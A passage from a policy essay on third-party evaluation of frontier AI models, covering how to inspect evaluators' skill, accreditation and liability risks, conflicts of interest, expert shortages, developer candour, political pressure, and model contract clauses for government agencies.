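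Kalkar and colleagues borrow an idea from forensic science to check evaluators' skill in practice. Forensic examiners receive test cases mixed in with their ordinary work and don't know which are which. For AI, an inspector could give an evaluator a model with a known hidden ability and see whether the evaluator finds it. Measuring skill this way would take a fair number of cases, because an evaluator that catches only half of them on average still has a 17% chance of catching at least seven out of ten.

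An oversight body would examine randomly chosen evaluations, important ones and those that drew credible complaints. It could accept the work, require corrections or find it seriously deficient. An evaluator that failed repeatedly would get no new assignments and could lose its accreditation. The inspectors would need to understand the tests, so the oversight body would compete with evaluators for the same scarce staff.

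Accreditation can do harm if it brings legal benefits before the inspections are good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Under Connecticut's pilot, a company that passes an assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, so a lenient evaluator could save its client money in court. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would keep angry developers from suing honest evaluators, but it would also prevent lawsuits by people harmed by an evaluator's carelessness.

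OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods mainly to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a competitor. A government would also want them to apply when an evaluator takes a job at the company they have just assessed.

### Too few experts

Strict independence rules could leave too few people to do the work. The Forum wants several organisations inside every frontier company. If six companies each had three teams of six people, the size of Apollo's team, that would take 108 people, a large share of the few hundred who now do this work. A four-year ban on anyone who had worked for a developer would shrink that pool.

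American heart specialists have a more moderate rule for writing medical guidelines. Bak-Coleman notes that a panel member with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could likewise let a recent OpenAI employee help design a test of OpenAI's model but leave the conclusions to colleagues. This wouldn't help a team of two, or one made up entirely of former employees. Some of the levy should therefore pay to train new evaluators, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. The strictest rules can apply first to reports that governments want to use in place of their own tests.

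### Less candour from developers

Developers may show evaluators less if everything the evaluators learn goes to a government. Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies already worry about the legal and reputational risks of what embedded evaluators might find. An engineer who would tell a visiting researcher about a near miss may say nothing if the conversation could end up in a regulator's file.

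Recording refusals discourages developers from withholding documents, but it won't make an engineer talk. An agency could promise not to seek fines for problems that a developer discloses and fixes promptly, while keeping its powers to act on concealment and serious harm. It would give up some enforcement cases but would probably learn about more problems. Even candid conversations are of limited use to a government if the evaluator can never pass on what it learns.

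The objection is hardest to answer for an agency that buys little and can't compel anyone, because a developer may refuse its terms. Charnock and colleagues propose, as a later step, that embedded evaluators take particularly serious concerns to a government body if other governance mechanisms have failed. A weak agency could settle for receiving those concerns and the list of refusals, and use the public report only to guide its own tests.

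### Political pressure

A government that picks evaluators can pick ones likely to give the result it wants. A minister may prefer a lenient evaluator to help a domestic company succeed, or a harsh one during a dispute with that company. The White House's request to hold models back from Britain's institute shows that the concern is realistic.

If evaluators are drawn at random, a minister can't choose who evaluates a particular model, though politicians could still influence who gets onto the list. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body need not be part of government, and cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers and formal appeals. A body outside government would also be free from government salary caps. But it can come under the industry's influence instead, so it should publish its reasons for adding or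 removing an evaluator, and a court or tribunal should be able to review them. When developers choose their own evaluators, the choice isn't neutral either, and nobody outside the company can appeal against it.

### Model clauses

An agency with no legal powers can put these terms in a purchasing contract, or publish them as its conditions for relying on a report:

1. Before testing starts, the developer tells the agency which evaluator will test which version of the model, and provides their contract, including any fee and free services.
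2. The agency may object to an evaluator that has a conflict of interest. If the developer keeps that evaluator, the agency will not use the report in place of its own test.
3. The evaluator may speak to the agency without the developer present.
4. The evaluator gives the agency a dated list of what it requested, what it received and what the developer refused.
5. The agency and the developer receive the full report on the same day. If the evaluator later changes it, the agency receives both versions and the reasons.
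6. The developer has ten working days to request cuts to the public version, and only to protect trade secrets, personal or customer data, or security. The evaluator marks each cut and says whether it affects the conclusions.
7. The evaluator may report that it had too little evidence. The agency will then treat the question as untested.
8. The developer will not reduce the evaluator's access or end its contract because of what it found.

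An agency with legal powers can replace clause 2, keep the rest and add these:

1. The agency draws the evaluator by lot from a published list, after removing those with conflicts of interest.
2. Developers pay a levy into a separate fund, which pays the evaluator for completed work whatever it finds.
3. The evaluator gets the same access as the developer's own staff who do comparable work. An independent arbitrator settles disputes within five working days.
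4. If the developer withholds evidence that the arbitrator has ordered it to provide, the model does not pass, and the agency may fine the developer.
5. Members of the evaluation team disclose their ties to any frontier developer over the past four years, and any job talks. Nobody with a significant tie decides the findings, and nobody on the team joins the developer for a year afterwards.
6. The agency enters each evaluation in a register before testing starts, and publishes the entry when the developer releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first.
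7. Inspectors re-grade a random sample of each evaluator's work every year and may suspend an evaluator, which can appeal.
8. Staff of the developer and the evaluator may report pressure to the agency in confidence, and neither employer may punish them for it.
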